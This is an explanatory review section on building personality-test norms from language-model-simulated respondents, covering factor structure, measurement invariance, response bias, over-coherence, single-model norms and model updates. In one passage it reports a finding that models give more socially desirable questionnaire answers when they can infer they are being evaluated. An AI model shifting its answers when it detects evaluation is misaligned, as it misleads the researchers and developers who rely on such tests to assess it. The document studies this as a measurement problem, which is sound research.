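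The records contained more information than the model used. A simple statistical method predicted 9% of the variance from them, although it had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions. Further training on human answers raised GPT-4.1's spread from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model then captured less than half as much of what was specific to each person's answers. Such a model could provide a better standard deviation for a familiar test, but there would be little reason to trust its spread on a new one.

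Bang and colleagues tried to counter the stereotypes. They found that backstories mostly made answers more random, so the same persona often answered differently when asked again. They instead gave each persona a level of interest in politics, ratings of six values, and statements of how its views on particular issues differed from those of people with similar politics. With one open model, the correlations between answers on unrelated issues were then 1.10 times as strong as among people, compared with 1.66 times for demographic personas adjusted to answer about as consistently.

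This method works only for issues named in the prompt, because the stated differences do not carry over to other issues. To use it for a personality norm, a researcher would have to specify how each nurse differs from the typical nurse on every trait in the test. As with assigned trait scores, the researcher would then be supplying most of the spread that the norm is meant to measure.

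## Does the test measure the same traits in simulated respondents?

As far as researchers have tested, the test measures only roughly the same traits in simulated respondents as in people. Their answers usually form groups that resemble human traits, but the answers are too consistent with one another, and traits that are distinct in people partly merge. A norm built from such answers can mislead even if its means and standard deviations match those of a human sample.

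### Factor structure and measurement invariance

Psychologists can't observe a trait directly, so they infer it from correlations between answers. People who say they trust others also tend to say they forgive easily, which suggests that both items reflect one trait, agreeableness. Factor analysis summarises the correlations among many items with a few underlying dimensions, called factors. A test's factor structure is the number of factors and the items that belong to each.

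A common model of an answer is

xᵢⱼ = aⱼ + λⱼθᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is respondent i's answer to item j, θᵢ is the respondent's trait level, and eᵢⱼ is random error. The loading λⱼ is the change in the answer when the trait rises by one unit, and the intercept aⱼ is the expected answer at a trait level of zero.

Measurement invariance is the condition that a test relates to the underlying trait in the same way in two groups, so that their scores can be compared. Researchers test it in stages, each stricter than the one before:

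- Configural invariance: the same items belong to the same factors in both groups.
- Metric invariance: the items also have the same loadings.
- Scalar invariance: the items also have the same intercepts, so two respondents with the same trait level have the same expected answers whichever group they belong to.

Comparing a score with another group's mean requires scalar invariance. Without it, a difference in scores may come from the items instead of the trait.

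Suppose an agreeableness scale has one item on trust and one on politeness. Both items have a loading of 0.6 among people, but among simulated respondents the loadings are 0.1 for trust and 1.1 for politeness. The loadings add up to 1.2 in both groups, so the scale scores can have the same mean and standard deviation, in which case a chatbot will get the same T-score from either norm. But a T-score of 60 on the human norm means that the chatbot is more trusting and polite than most people, whereas on the simulated norm it means little more than that the chatbot is polite.

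Differences in structure matter even more for profiles of several traits. Suppose a chatbot has a T-score of 65 on agreeableness and 50 on conscientiousness. In a norm sample where the two traits correlate at r, the difference between a respondent's two T-scores has a standard deviation of 10 × √(2(1 − r)). If r is 0.3, the standard deviation is 11.8, and about 10% of respondents will score at least 15 points higher on agreeableness than on conscientiousness. If r is 0.9, the standard deviation is 4.5, and only about one respondent in 2,500 will have a gap that large. The chatbot's profile is therefore very rare in the second sample but not in the first, even though each trait has the same mean and standard deviation in both.

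### Do the same traits appear?

The six HEXACO traits come from research on the adjectives people use to describe personality. In 2004, Ashton, Lee and Goldberg analysed how 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (Mercer, Martin and Swatton, 2025) repeated the study with 310 personas played by GPT-4, with occupations matched to the 2021 census for England and Wales. GPT-4 wrote each persona's biography, including hobbies, and two positive facts and one negative fact about the persona's personality. It then rated how accurately each adjective described the persona, on a nine-point scale.

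When the researchers extracted six factors, only three clearly resembled HEXACO traits: honesty-humility, extraversion and agreeableness. Emotionality and conscientiousness did not appear. The solution with the most consistent factors had ten factors and split emotionality into separate ones for femininity or masculinity, sentimentality and anxiety. A single norm for emotionality would therefore combine qualities that vary separately among these personas.

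The highest loading in the personas' six-factor solution was 0.91, compared with 0.66 in the human study. Mercer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the personas answered more consistently than people. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the human study kept its factors uncorrelated, while Mercer and colleagues let theirs correlate, which can produce loadings above 1. In their ten-factor solution, "womanly" had a loading of 1.07.

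The personas did have stable traits of some kind. Mercer and colleagues also gave them a 100-item HEXACO questionnaire and correlated the results with scores on the most similar adjective factors. The absolute correlations were between 0.81 and 0.93 for four traits, 0.69 for emotionality and 0.45 for openness. The correlations were almost as strong when Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the questionnaire for the same personas. A simulated trait can therefore be consistent across tests and models without matching the human trait of the same name.

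All 310 personas gave the same answer to seven adjectives: "adulterous", "flammable", "homicidal", "illiterate", "lewd", "murderous" and "sadistic". Mercer and colleagues suspect that safety training caused this. An item like this has a standard deviation of zero, so it adds nothing to a norm's spread and gives no information about factor structure.

A second set of personas, most of them in professional jobs, gave identical answers to 44 adjectives, including "dishonest" and "untrustworthy", and no honesty factor appeared. The researchers attribute this to the biographies, in which GPT-4 had mostly invented mild faults such as bad time management. They had corrected this for the census-matched personas, whose faults were more varied. A small change in how a researcher asks for character flaws can therefore determine whether an honesty factor appears.

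*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared simulated respondents with the specific people they represented. The human sample was 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered four questionnaires on work performance, work engagement and attitudes to organisational change, with 68 items and 12 subscales in total. The researchers gave 37 models the demographic and job details of 100 of these employees and had the models answer in Lithuanian. The questionnaires do not measure personality, but their rating scales are similar to those in personality tests.

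To compare the factors, the researchers used Tucker's congruence coefficient. For an item's loadings aⱼ in one group and bⱼ in the other, it is

φ = Σaⱼbⱼ / √(Σaⱼ² × Σbⱼ²)

A congruence of 1 means the two sets of loadings are proportional. Psychologists conventionally regard 0.85 to 0.94 as a fair match. But researchers first pair the factors that fit best, so even unrelated factors can get a high value. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the items 500 times to measure how much congruence would arise by chance.

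| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average by chance | Models significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

The models clearly reproduced the structure of work performance. The seven models that did not pass had no usable factor solution. Work engagement had the highest congruence, but chance alone produced almost as much, so a researcher who relied on the conventional threshold would have been overconfident in that result.

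### Answers that fit together too well

Simulated respondents also distinguish too little between related traits, a problem that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė call over-coherence. They counted two subscales as indistinguishable if items correlated almost as strongly across the subscales as within them. Four of the 12 pairs of subscales met this criterion among the employees, and about two thirds did among the simulated respondents. One possible explanation is that a model bases its answers to all seemingly related items on a single impression of the persona, such as "hardworking".

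Attitude surveys show the same pattern. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 items. A single dimension explained more of the variation among personas than among people, and the personas lacked some of the smaller dimensions found in the human answers. Accounting for demographic traits reduced the coherence of the personas' answers far more than that of people's answers, which suggests that much of the personas' coherence comes from the demographic details in the prompts.

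Suchecki and Florès measured the effective number of dimensions in answers to 15 attitude questions. This number would be 15 if the answers were all uncorrelated and equally variable, and 1 if they always rose and fell together. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini.

In the American surveys that Bang and colleagues used, opinions on unrelated issues correlated 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly among demographic personas as among people. The highest figure was for GPT-6.1-Sol, which answered all of a persona's questions in one request and so may have adjusted later answers to fit earlier ones.

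Over-coherence can hide variance compression in a scale score. In the earlier example of a ten-item scale, people's scores had a standard deviation of 0.61. If simulated respondents have an item standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 1, but an average correlation between items of 0.7 instead of 0.3, their scores have a standard deviation of 0.60. The norm's spread is nearly right because the two errors cancel, but they may not cancel on another scale.

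Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers to match the human distribution for each question, but on one survey the correlations between unrelated issues were still 1.5 to 2.4 times the human level. Raising the temperature or adding backstories lowered the correlations, but mostly by making the answers random. With these changes, one model's personas had only 33% to 59% of the test-retest reliability of people who answered again after ten days.

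Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė instead instructed six models to use the whole scale and to answer with the natural variability of a real person. The answers became more varied, but the correlations between items did not become more like those in human data. Showing the models three real people's complete answers had almost no effect.

The researchers also compared the language models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces the distribution of each item and the correlations between items. They fitted it to the answers of the 163 employees the language models were not asked to simulate. On a combined score for similarity to the human data, where 1 is a perfect match, the copula scored 0.82 and the best language model, MiniMax-M3, scored 0.81. The real answers of the 100 employees whom the language models simulated scored 0.89.

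A copula cannot provide a norm for a test that nobody has taken, because it requires human answers to the same test. Without those answers, researchers also cannot check whether simulated respondents are over-coherent.

### Correct group differences, wrong connections

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also changed one detail of each profile at a time and had the models answer again. The table shows the average change across the 12 subscales, in human standard deviations, next to the average difference between the real groups.

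| Changed detail | Change in simulated answers | Difference between real groups |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or non-manager | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| University or secondary education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Woman or man | 0.06 | 0.11, not significant |

Unlike many of the personas in the previous section, these simulated employees did not exaggerate group differences on average. The education comparison is uncertain because only 15 of the employees had no more than secondary education.

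Simulated respondents can show realistic group differences even when the correlations between their answers are unrealistic. For the item "I don't like changes", 31 models repeatedly simulated 30 employees. Each profile included a rating of how relevant recent changes at work were to that employee. The simulated dislike of change correlated at −0.72 with this rating, compared with −0.14 in the full human sample. It correlated at only 0.05 with the same employees' real answers. The models had based their answers largely on one line of the profile. If many items depend on the same few lines, they will correlate too strongly with one another.

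### Direct tests of invariance

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested invariance directly with the Big Five. Four models answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory as Americans from a large panel, using seven versions of the persona, ranging from demographics alone to extensive survey answers.

Zhang and Ma expected the usual tests of scalar invariance to fail simply because simulated respondents vary too little, so they used a network method that focuses on how the items relate to one another. It links two items if their answers are still correlated after accounting for all the other items. It uses clusters of closely linked items instead of factors, and the total strength of an item's links within its cluster instead of its loading.

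Gemma-4-31B produced the expected five clusters with every version of the persona, while the other three models did so with only some versions. No comparison between simulated and human respondents reached metric invariance. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, which were often stronger among simulated respondents. Richer personas predicted people's answers better but did not remove these differences.

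The results were better on a 60-item Big Five questionnaire that 702 people had taken. Fewer than half of the items had different loadings for human and simulated respondents, which Zhang and Ma classify as partial metric invariance. But the human answers did not form five clean clusters either, so this was an easier test of whether the models reproduced the Big Five. The network method also doesn't test scalar invariance, which is required for comparing a score with a norm's mean.

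Zhang and Ma also tried to correct the simulated answers with equipercentile equating, which replaces each simulated answer with the human answer at the same percentile. This makes the two distributions match, but it consistently lowered the correlations between the simulated respondents' answers and those of their human counterparts. A likely reason is that the method has to add randomness. If every simulated respondent answers 4 to an item that people answer with 3, 4 or 5, nothing in the simulated answers indicates which respondents should get a 3.

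A regression-based correction did somewhat better. It used real answers from part of the sample to estimate the model's error on each item. This almost eliminated the differences in average trait scores but had little effect on the correlations with people's answers. Like rescaling, it requires human answers to the same items.

A test must measure the same traits in the AI characters that make up its norm sample as in the chatbots that researchers will compare with them, but it does not need to reproduce the factor structure found in humans. Checking that the traits match is hard because factor analysis needs many respondents, and a single chatbot provides only one set of answers.

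In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) treated 244 different models as the respondents. They did not find the five-factor structure. Four of the Big Five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. So even if simulated norms reproduced the human structure perfectly, they would not show that a chatbot's agreeableness and conscientiousness are separate traits.

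### Separating traits from response bias

Response bias can make items appear to measure a common trait. If some respondents choose high numbers and others low ones, all the forward-keyed items on a scale will correlate, even if no respondent has considered their content. Researchers can use reverse-keyed items to separate the effect of response bias from that of a common trait.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, model the answer of respondent i to item j as

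xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale, θᵢ is the trait level, bᵢ is the respondent's bias and εᵢⱼ is random noise. The keying kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The answers xᵢⱼ are raw, before any reverse-scoring. Averaged over many items, the noise largely cancels, and the respondent's mean answers to forward-keyed items (F) and reverse-keyed items (R) are

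Fᵢ = θᵢ + bᵢ

Rᵢ = 2m − θᵢ + bᵢ

On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent with a trait level of 4 and no bias has F = 4 and R = 2. A bias of 0.5 raises both means, to 4.5 and 2.5. The trait therefore moves the two means in opposite directions, while bias moves them in the same direction. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of F and R across respondents is

Cov(F, R) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

where σ_b² is the variance of the bias and σ_θ² is the variance of the trait. F and R each have a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b², so their correlation is

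ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

Rearranging the formula gives bias's share of the variation between respondents as (1 + ρ) / 2. Respondents therefore differ mainly in bias when the correlation ρ is positive and mainly in the trait when it is negative.

Meyer and colleagues applied this test to IPIP's 300-item Big Five questionnaire, using answers from 20,993 people and 56 models. Among people, the correlations ranged from −0.82 for neuroticism to −0.69 for agreeableness, so bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation. Among models, they ranged from +0.61 for agreeableness to +0.81 for extraversion, so bias accounted for 81% to 90%. Without the five models that gave the same answer to every item, the correlations were still at least +0.55.

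The bias was only weakly related to model size. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, but their correlations were still outside the human range. Some models favoured high answers and others low ones, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain the result.

This finding also casts doubt on high values of Cronbach's alpha. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks with different proportions of reverse-keyed items. The models' answers appeared less consistent as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 among people. The models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 when almost all the items were forward-keyed, and it fell to around zero or below when the keying was balanced.

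The share of 81% to 90% is a ratio, so it can be high because models differ greatly in bias or because they differ little in the trait. Small trait differences probably contribute, since developers train most chatbots to act as similar helpful assistants. Meyer and colleagues found that the models' estimated trait levels clustered near the midpoint.

### Running the test on a simulated sample

Meyer and colleagues tested models without personas. Their results do not carry over directly to simulated respondents, because personas are supposed to differ in their traits, which increases the trait variance, σ_θ². For example, if a group of default assistants has a bias variance of 0.10 and a trait variance of 0.02, the correlation is +0.67 and bias accounts for 83% of the variation. If a group of personas has the same bias variance but a trait variance of 0.50, the correlation is −0.67 and bias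 accounts for 17%.

A researcher could test a simulated norm as follows:

1. Choose a questionnaire with many forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items for each trait. The one used by Meyer and colleagues had at least 24 of each.
2. Give it to every simulated respondent once, with the same instructions and order of answer options.
3. Calculate each respondent's mean raw answer to the forward-keyed items and to the reverse-keyed items.
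4. Correlate the two means across respondents, separately for each trait, and compare the results with the human range of −0.69 to −0.82.

Varying the instructions would make the result hard to interpret, because a model may favour high answers under one wording and low answers under another. If the norm pools several models, the researcher should run the test within each model as well as across the whole sample. Otherwise, differences in bias between models could look like differences between personas.

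The correlation detects only bias that varies between respondents. In a single-model norm, one model plays every respondent, so the bias may be nearly the same for all of them. The researcher therefore also needs to calculate the average bias, the mean of (F + R) / 2 − m, and compare it with the average bias of human respondents.

A constant bias cancels out on a balanced scale, but not on an unbalanced one. With eight forward-keyed items and two reverse-keyed ones, a bias of 0.4 raises every score by 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.24 points. If the norm's standard deviation is 0.35, this lowers the T-score of a chatbot without the bias by about 7 points.

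No published study appears to have run the full test on simulated respondents' answers to a personality questionnaire. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė came closest, using workplace questionnaires. They had 31 models play the same 30 employees and, for each model, correlated raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items about organisational change. The correlation was negative for every model. It averaged −0.52, and the weakest was −0.08.

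If Meyer and colleagues' formula applies, these values mean that bias accounts for about 24% of the variation on average and 46% in the worst case. These estimates are rough because there were few reverse-keyed items and noise pulls the correlation towards zero. Still, they suggest that personas can make trait differences larger than differences in bias.

The audit also measured average bias, using the 100 employees and all 37 models. On average, the models agreed more than people did by 0.24 human standard deviations, but individual models ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Nova 2 Lite. A model can therefore pass the correlation test and still shift the scores on an unbalanced scale.

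Serapio-García and colleagues reported favourable validity results using the same 300-item questionnaire as Meyer and colleagues, but those results do not establish that personality tests measure the same traits in simulated respondents. A 60-item scale can reach an alpha of 0.95 when the average correlation between its items is only 0.24, so answers can be considerably biased even when alpha is high. Anyone with the original answers could run the forward-reverse test without questioning the models again.

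A poor result would still need interpretation, because an answer that looks like bias may reflect an item's content. Mercer and colleagues checked 342 pairs of opposite adjectives and found that their personas often gave inconsistent answers to "ladylike" and "unladylike". Of the 200 personas that did so, 199 were men, and they rated both words as extremely inaccurate. Rejecting both words counts as a bias towards low answers in Meyer and colleagues' model, but these personas probably rejected them because they treated both as applying only to women.

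## What does it mean to score a model against its own simulations?

A score against a single-model norm measures how a model's default assistant differs from the other characters the model plays. The model taking the test also produces the comparison group, so the score does not compare the assistant with people or with other chatbots. Anything that shifts the assistant and the characters by the same amount leaves the score unchanged.

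### What cancels and what does not

Let X₀ be the default assistant's score on a scale and Xᵢ the score of persona i. Each score is the sum of a trait level θ and a response bias b:

X₀ = θ₀ + b₀

Xᵢ = θᵢ + bᵢ

Here b is the part of the bias that remains after reverse-scoring. It can also stand for other errors that raise a score without a higher trait level, such as a preference for flattering answers, which a balanced scale does not remove. If the personas have an average trait level of θ̄, an average bias of b̄ and a standard deviation of S, the assistant's z-score is

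z = [(θ₀ − θ̄) + (b₀ − b̄)] / S

A single-model norm has the advantage of cancelling any bias that the assistant and the personas share. Suppose a model adds 0.4 points to every agreeableness score. The assistant's trait level is 3.8, so it scores 4.2. The personas' average trait level is 3.6, so they average 4.0. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the assistant's T-score is 53, the same as it would be without the bias. Against an unbiased human norm with a mean of 3.6 and the same standard deviation, its T-score would be 60, and the extra 7 points would come from the bias.

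A bias does not cancel if it affects the default assistant and the role-played personas differently. If the bias adds 0.4 to the assistant's score but only 0.1 to the personas' scores, the personas average 3.7 and the assistant's T-score rises to 58.

According to *The Personality Trap*, Salecha and colleagues found that models' Big Five answers become more socially desirable when the models can infer that they are being evaluated. This shift may be stronger when a model answers as itself than when it plays a character such as a retired nurse. Role-play probably does not remove it, though, since the 826 students simulated by GPT-4o averaged 5.89 out of 6 on the Eysenck questionnaire's lie scale, which measures socially desirable answering.

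A researcher can apply Meyer and colleagues' calculation to both the assistant and the personas, using the same items, to directly measure the difference in their tendency to favour high or low numbers.

The subtraction also removes shared changes in the trait itself. Suppose further training makes every character the model plays, including the assistant, kinder by 0.5 points. The assistant rises from 4.2 to 4.7, the personas' mean rises from 4.0 to 4.5, and the T-score stays at 53. A developer checking whether the training had made the chatbot kinder would see no change. In practice, the changes cancel only approximately, because a persona that already scores 4.9 can rise by only 0.1.

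### Two models with the same score

Suppose two chatbots, A and B, give identical answers to an agreeableness scale, and each is scored against its own personas.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant's score | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Personas' mean | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Personas' standard deviation | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| z-score | +1 | −1 |
| T-score | 60 | 40 |

A appears more agreeable than average and B less agreeable, although a user would get the same answers from both. Even if B's assistant scored higher than A's, at 4.3, its T-score would be only 43, compared with A's 60. B's developer could also raise the T-score without changing the assistant, by training the model to play harsher characters.

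Pooling the two sets of personas in equal numbers would give a mean of 4.05 and a standard deviation of 0.65, and each chatbot would have a T-score of 52. Comparing models therefore requires the same norm for all of them.

Differences of this size occur in practice. The agreeableness score of 4.2 gives a T-score of 34 against GPT-4o's personas in *The Personality Trap*. The same score would give a T-score of 57 against Llama 3.2 3B's personas, which had a mean of 3.94 and a standard deviation of 0.36.

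### How strongly the model plays its roles

The standard deviation in the denominator, S, depends on how much persona prompts change the model's answers. If they change the answers only a little, S is small, and the model's assistant gets an extreme T-score for a small difference from the personas.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured this responsiveness in seven pairs of small open models, each a base model and a version with further training. They changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as risk tolerance, and recorded how far the model's preference between two answers moved. After the further training, the average effect was 0.76 to 4.96 times as large as before, depending on the pair.

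If the spread of scale scores changed by the same factors, an assistant one standard deviation above its personas' mean would get a T-score between 52 and 63, even if its distance from that mean stayed the same. The real range would probably be narrower, because scale scores have an upper limit, unlike the log odds in which the study measured effects.

Responsiveness also varies by trait. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) found that specifying a trait in the prompt clearly raised openness and neuroticism in dialogue, but had a weaker effect on agreeableness and conscientiousness. If questionnaire answers follow the same pattern, agreeableness will vary less across personas than openness, so scoring half a point above the personas' mean will produce a higher T-score for agreeableness. A peak in the assistant's profile could then mean only that the model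 is bad at varying that trait.

The length of the persona descriptions can also affect the norm's spread. When Zhou and colleagues inserted a trait statement into a full written profile, it had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own. The total spread would not necessarily shrink this much, because real biographies differ in more than one sentence and the result comes from base models. But norms made from long biographies and from single sentences can have different standard deviations even if the personas' intended traits are the same.

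A model that responds more to personas does not necessarily give a better norm. Zhou and colleagues also compared models with American survey data, and the more responsive version matched people less well in six of eight comparisons. Using human data to adjust the temperature removed almost all of this disadvantage, but it could not correct the direction of differences between groups. The models got the direction right only 57% to 70% of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed on it 95% of the time.

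Models sometimes barely adopt the persona they are given. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, and it answered that Alibaba had developed it. A simulated respondent like this may give the assistant's answers to the questionnaire. If 30% of model A's norm sample were copies of its assistant, the mean would rise from 3.6 to 3.78, the standard deviation would fall from 0.60 to 0.57, and the assistant's T-score would fall from 60 to 57. A researcher can't detect this problem from questionnaire ratings, but can look for it by also asking each simulated respondent who it is, as Lu and colleagues did.

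### More personas do not add models

A researcher might hope to make a norm more dependable by adding personas. This does not help if the norm is supposed to hold for chat models in general. Suppose M models, drawn independently, each play n independently drawn personas. The error variance of the norm's mean is

σ²(model) / M + σ²(persona) / (Mn)

Here σ²(model) is the variance of the models' average persona scores, and σ²(persona) is the variance of persona scores within one model. In a single-model norm, M is 1, so the first term stays at σ²(model) no matter how many personas the researcher adds.

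The five models in *The Personality Trap* give a rough idea of how much scores vary between models and within one model. Their personas' average agreeableness ranged from 3.94 to 4.56, with a standard deviation between models of about 0.25. The typical standard deviation among one model's personas was about 0.30. The table uses these two values to calculate the standard error of the norm's mean, with 10 T-score points equal to 0.30.

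| Norm sample | Standard error in T-score points |
|---|---|
| 1 model, 200 personas | 8.4 |
| 1 model, 10,000 personas | 8.3 |
| 5 models, 40 personas each | 3.8 |
| 41 models, 100 personas each | 1.3 |

A random sample of 200 people gives a standard error of 0.7 points. Spreading 200 personas over five models helps far more than increasing one model's personas to 10,000. Five models are too few to estimate σ²(model) precisely. These five are also old now, and newer models may agree more or less closely.

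Repeating the simulation with the same model would not reveal the problem. When GPT-4o generated ten populations from the same input for *The Personality Trap*, the share of women had a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, far less than the differences between the five models.

Even pooling many models, as *MindShift* did with 41, helps less than the formula suggests if the models resemble one another. If their average persona scores correlate at ρ, the first term becomes

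σ²(model) × (1 + (M − 1) × ρ) / M

With a correlation of 0.5, this never falls below half of σ²(model). An error that all models share does not contribute to σ²(model), so comparing models cannot reveal it.

The same limit applies when the target population is people. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which 40% of people would answer a test question correctly, but 60% of simulated respondents would. As the number of simulated answers grows, the confidence interval narrows around 60%, and after about 18 answers it no longer includes the true 40%.

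Huang and colleagues used questions with known human answers to estimate how many simulated answers a researcher can use before the interval becomes misleadingly narrow, and from this calculated how many human respondents each model could stand in for. GPT-4o, the best of the eight models on opinion questions, was about as informative as 58 people. On school mathematics, every model was about as informative as 20 people or fewer. Even the highest figure, 58, is well below the 200 respondents that EFPA considers the minimum for most purposes. However, none of the questions measured personality, and stronger models now exist.

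### Writing, answering and rating

A model can influence its own norm by writing the personas, answering the items as those personas, or rating any free-text answers. A researcher can remove each of these influences separately.

When a model writes the personas, its output determines what kinds of people the norm includes. *The Personality Trap* compares Big Five Inventory scores before and after this step. The original simulated students had standard deviations of 0.71 for extraversion and 0.43 for agreeableness. GPT-4o then turned their Eysenck answers into written personas and answered the inventory as those personas. The standard deviation doubled to 1.49 for extraversion, the trait specified in the Eysenck answers, and nearly halved to 0.23 for agreeableness.

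The personas' extraversion scores on the Eysenck questionnaire were even more extreme. They averaged 2.16 on a scale from 0 to 6, with a standard deviation of 2.85. The largest possible standard deviation for that mean is 2.88, so almost every persona must have scored as either a complete introvert or a complete extravert.

A researcher can avoid this loop by using either records of real people or personas written by another model. Mercer and colleagues' results with Claude suggest that much of the pattern may already be in the biographies, so changing only the model that answers may not be enough.

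The z-score formula describes the answering loop. If a different model plays the personas, the norm no longer moves when the tested model changes, so the T-score can show a change that affects all of that model's characters. But the tested model's bias no longer cancels, so the researcher has to choose between detecting such changes and cancelling the bias.

The rating loop arises only with free-text answers, such as those Zheng and colleagues collected. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) tested whether a model rates its own text differently than other raters do. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 answers to survey questions in five communication styles, aiming each answer at a particular rating from 1 to 5. Claude and GPT-4o then rated the answers, as did a program that compared each answer with a sample statement for every point on the scale. Each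 rating's error is its difference from the intended rating.

| Rater | Exact matches | Average error | Variance of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| Comparison program | 50% | +0.08 | 0.87 |

Vera Pichardo interprets the small error variance as a sign that language models' ratings are artificially precise. The results do not establish this, because greater accuracy also reduces error variance, and both language models matched the intended rating more often than the program did. The variance also measures rating errors, not differences between respondents, so it is not evidence that self-rating makes a norm too narrow. GPT-4o's results were nearly the same as Claude's, which suggests that little of the effect comes from a model rating its own text.

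The average error is more relevant to a norm. A constant error of −0.23 would cancel if Claude rated both the assistant's and the personas' answers. But Claude's error was close to zero for answers aimed at the ends of the scale and −0.66 for answers aimed at 2. If many of the personas' answers were at 2 and the assistant's were mostly at 5, the norm's mean would be too low and the assistant's T-score would probably be too high.

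### A narrower question

Much of this criticism no longer applies if the researcher asks only how the assistant differs from the characters the same model can play. The target population then includes only that model's characters, so differences between models are not errors, and it is useful that shared bias cancels out.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the assistant as one of the many characters that a language model can simulate. If so, the assistant is the same kind of thing as the simulated respondents, and comparing them could show what distinguishes the character that developers trained from the others the model can produce.

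Lu and colleagues made this kind of comparison inside the models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, each model answered 240 questions under five persona prompts. They averaged the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, to get a vector for each role. They used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these vectors differ, and located the default assistant along the same directions.

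On the most important component, the assistant was only 3% of the way in from one end of the range covered by the roles. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were near the same end, while bards and ghosts were near the other. On the other nine of the top ten components, the assistant was 27% to 50% of the way in from the nearer end, which makes it fairly ordinary in those respects among the characters these models can play.

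These figures describe internal activations, not test scores, and they do not predict the assistant's T-score for any trait. They also aren't percentiles, because they measure the assistant's position between the lowest and highest roles. Adding one very unusual character could change that position considerably while leaving the assistant's percentile almost the same. The components don't correspond to the Big Five either. The main one separates assistant-like roles from fantastical ones, a difference that a questionnaire might not measure.

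The assistant's own position can move during a conversation. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to the default in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away when a simulated user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. The most recent message predicted the model's position well. Test items about feelings or about being an AI might therefore change the character the researcher is trying to measure.

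### Why human norms are different

A person who takes a test with human norms usually belongs to the population that the norm sample represents. They could have been in the sample, and their personality doesn't affect how the other respondents answered. This gives percentiles a clear meaning. For example, a randomly chosen member of the population has a 2% chance of scoring above the 98th percentile.

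Developers trained the default assistant for a particular purpose, and the researcher chose the other characters, so the assistant is not a random draw from the model's characters and can fall outside the comparison group's range. In the police scenarios of Yost and colleagues, every archetype scored lower on honesty-humility than the unprompted model, by 1.29 to 5.42 standard deviations. Yost and colleagues suggest that law-enforcement characters favour authority over humility. If so, the gap reflects the choice of characters as much as it reflects the model.

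A closer human parallel is an actor who completes a questionnaire as fifty characters and then as herself. The results can show that she is gentler than her roles, but not that she is gentler than another actor, who may have the same personality and simply play villains better. Psychologists call a score ipsative when it compares a person with their own other results instead of with other people. Ipsative scores are unsuitable for ranking people, and scores from a single-model norm are unsuitable for ranking models for the same reason.

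A chatbot doesn't belong to the population that a human norm sample is drawn from either. But the sample stays the same whichever chatbot takes the test, so researchers can at least use it to compare two chatbots.

### What a model update does to the norm

When a developer updates a model, the assistant's score, the personas' mean and their standard deviation can all change. Suppose the agreeableness score of model A's assistant rises from 4.2 to 4.4, while its personas' mean rises from 3.6 to 4.0 and their standard deviation falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The assistant's T-score rises from 60 to 63 against the old personas because it has become more agreeable, but falls to 58 against the new ones because it is now less distinct from the other characters.

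The old norm is better for tracking the assistant over time, but a new one is needed to compare the assistant with the characters the model plays now. Bias no longer cancels out with the old norm, because a different version of the model produced its answers.

A researcher cannot safely update the old norm by multiplying every difference between personas by the same factor. In OLMo-3, one of the models Zhou and colleagues studied, the first stage of post-training strengthened the persona attribute's effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender on all three types of question. In 40 of 42 attempts, borrowing the pattern of changes from another model predicted the new answers less accurately than a single multiplier fitted to the new model.

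A single multiplier worked much better for a later stage of training, in which models learn from preferences between pairs of answers. It removed 69% to 78% of the error from assuming no change, compared with 3% to 37% for the earlier stage. Minor updates may therefore need only a simple correction, but the researcher needs answers from the new version to check whether one is enough.

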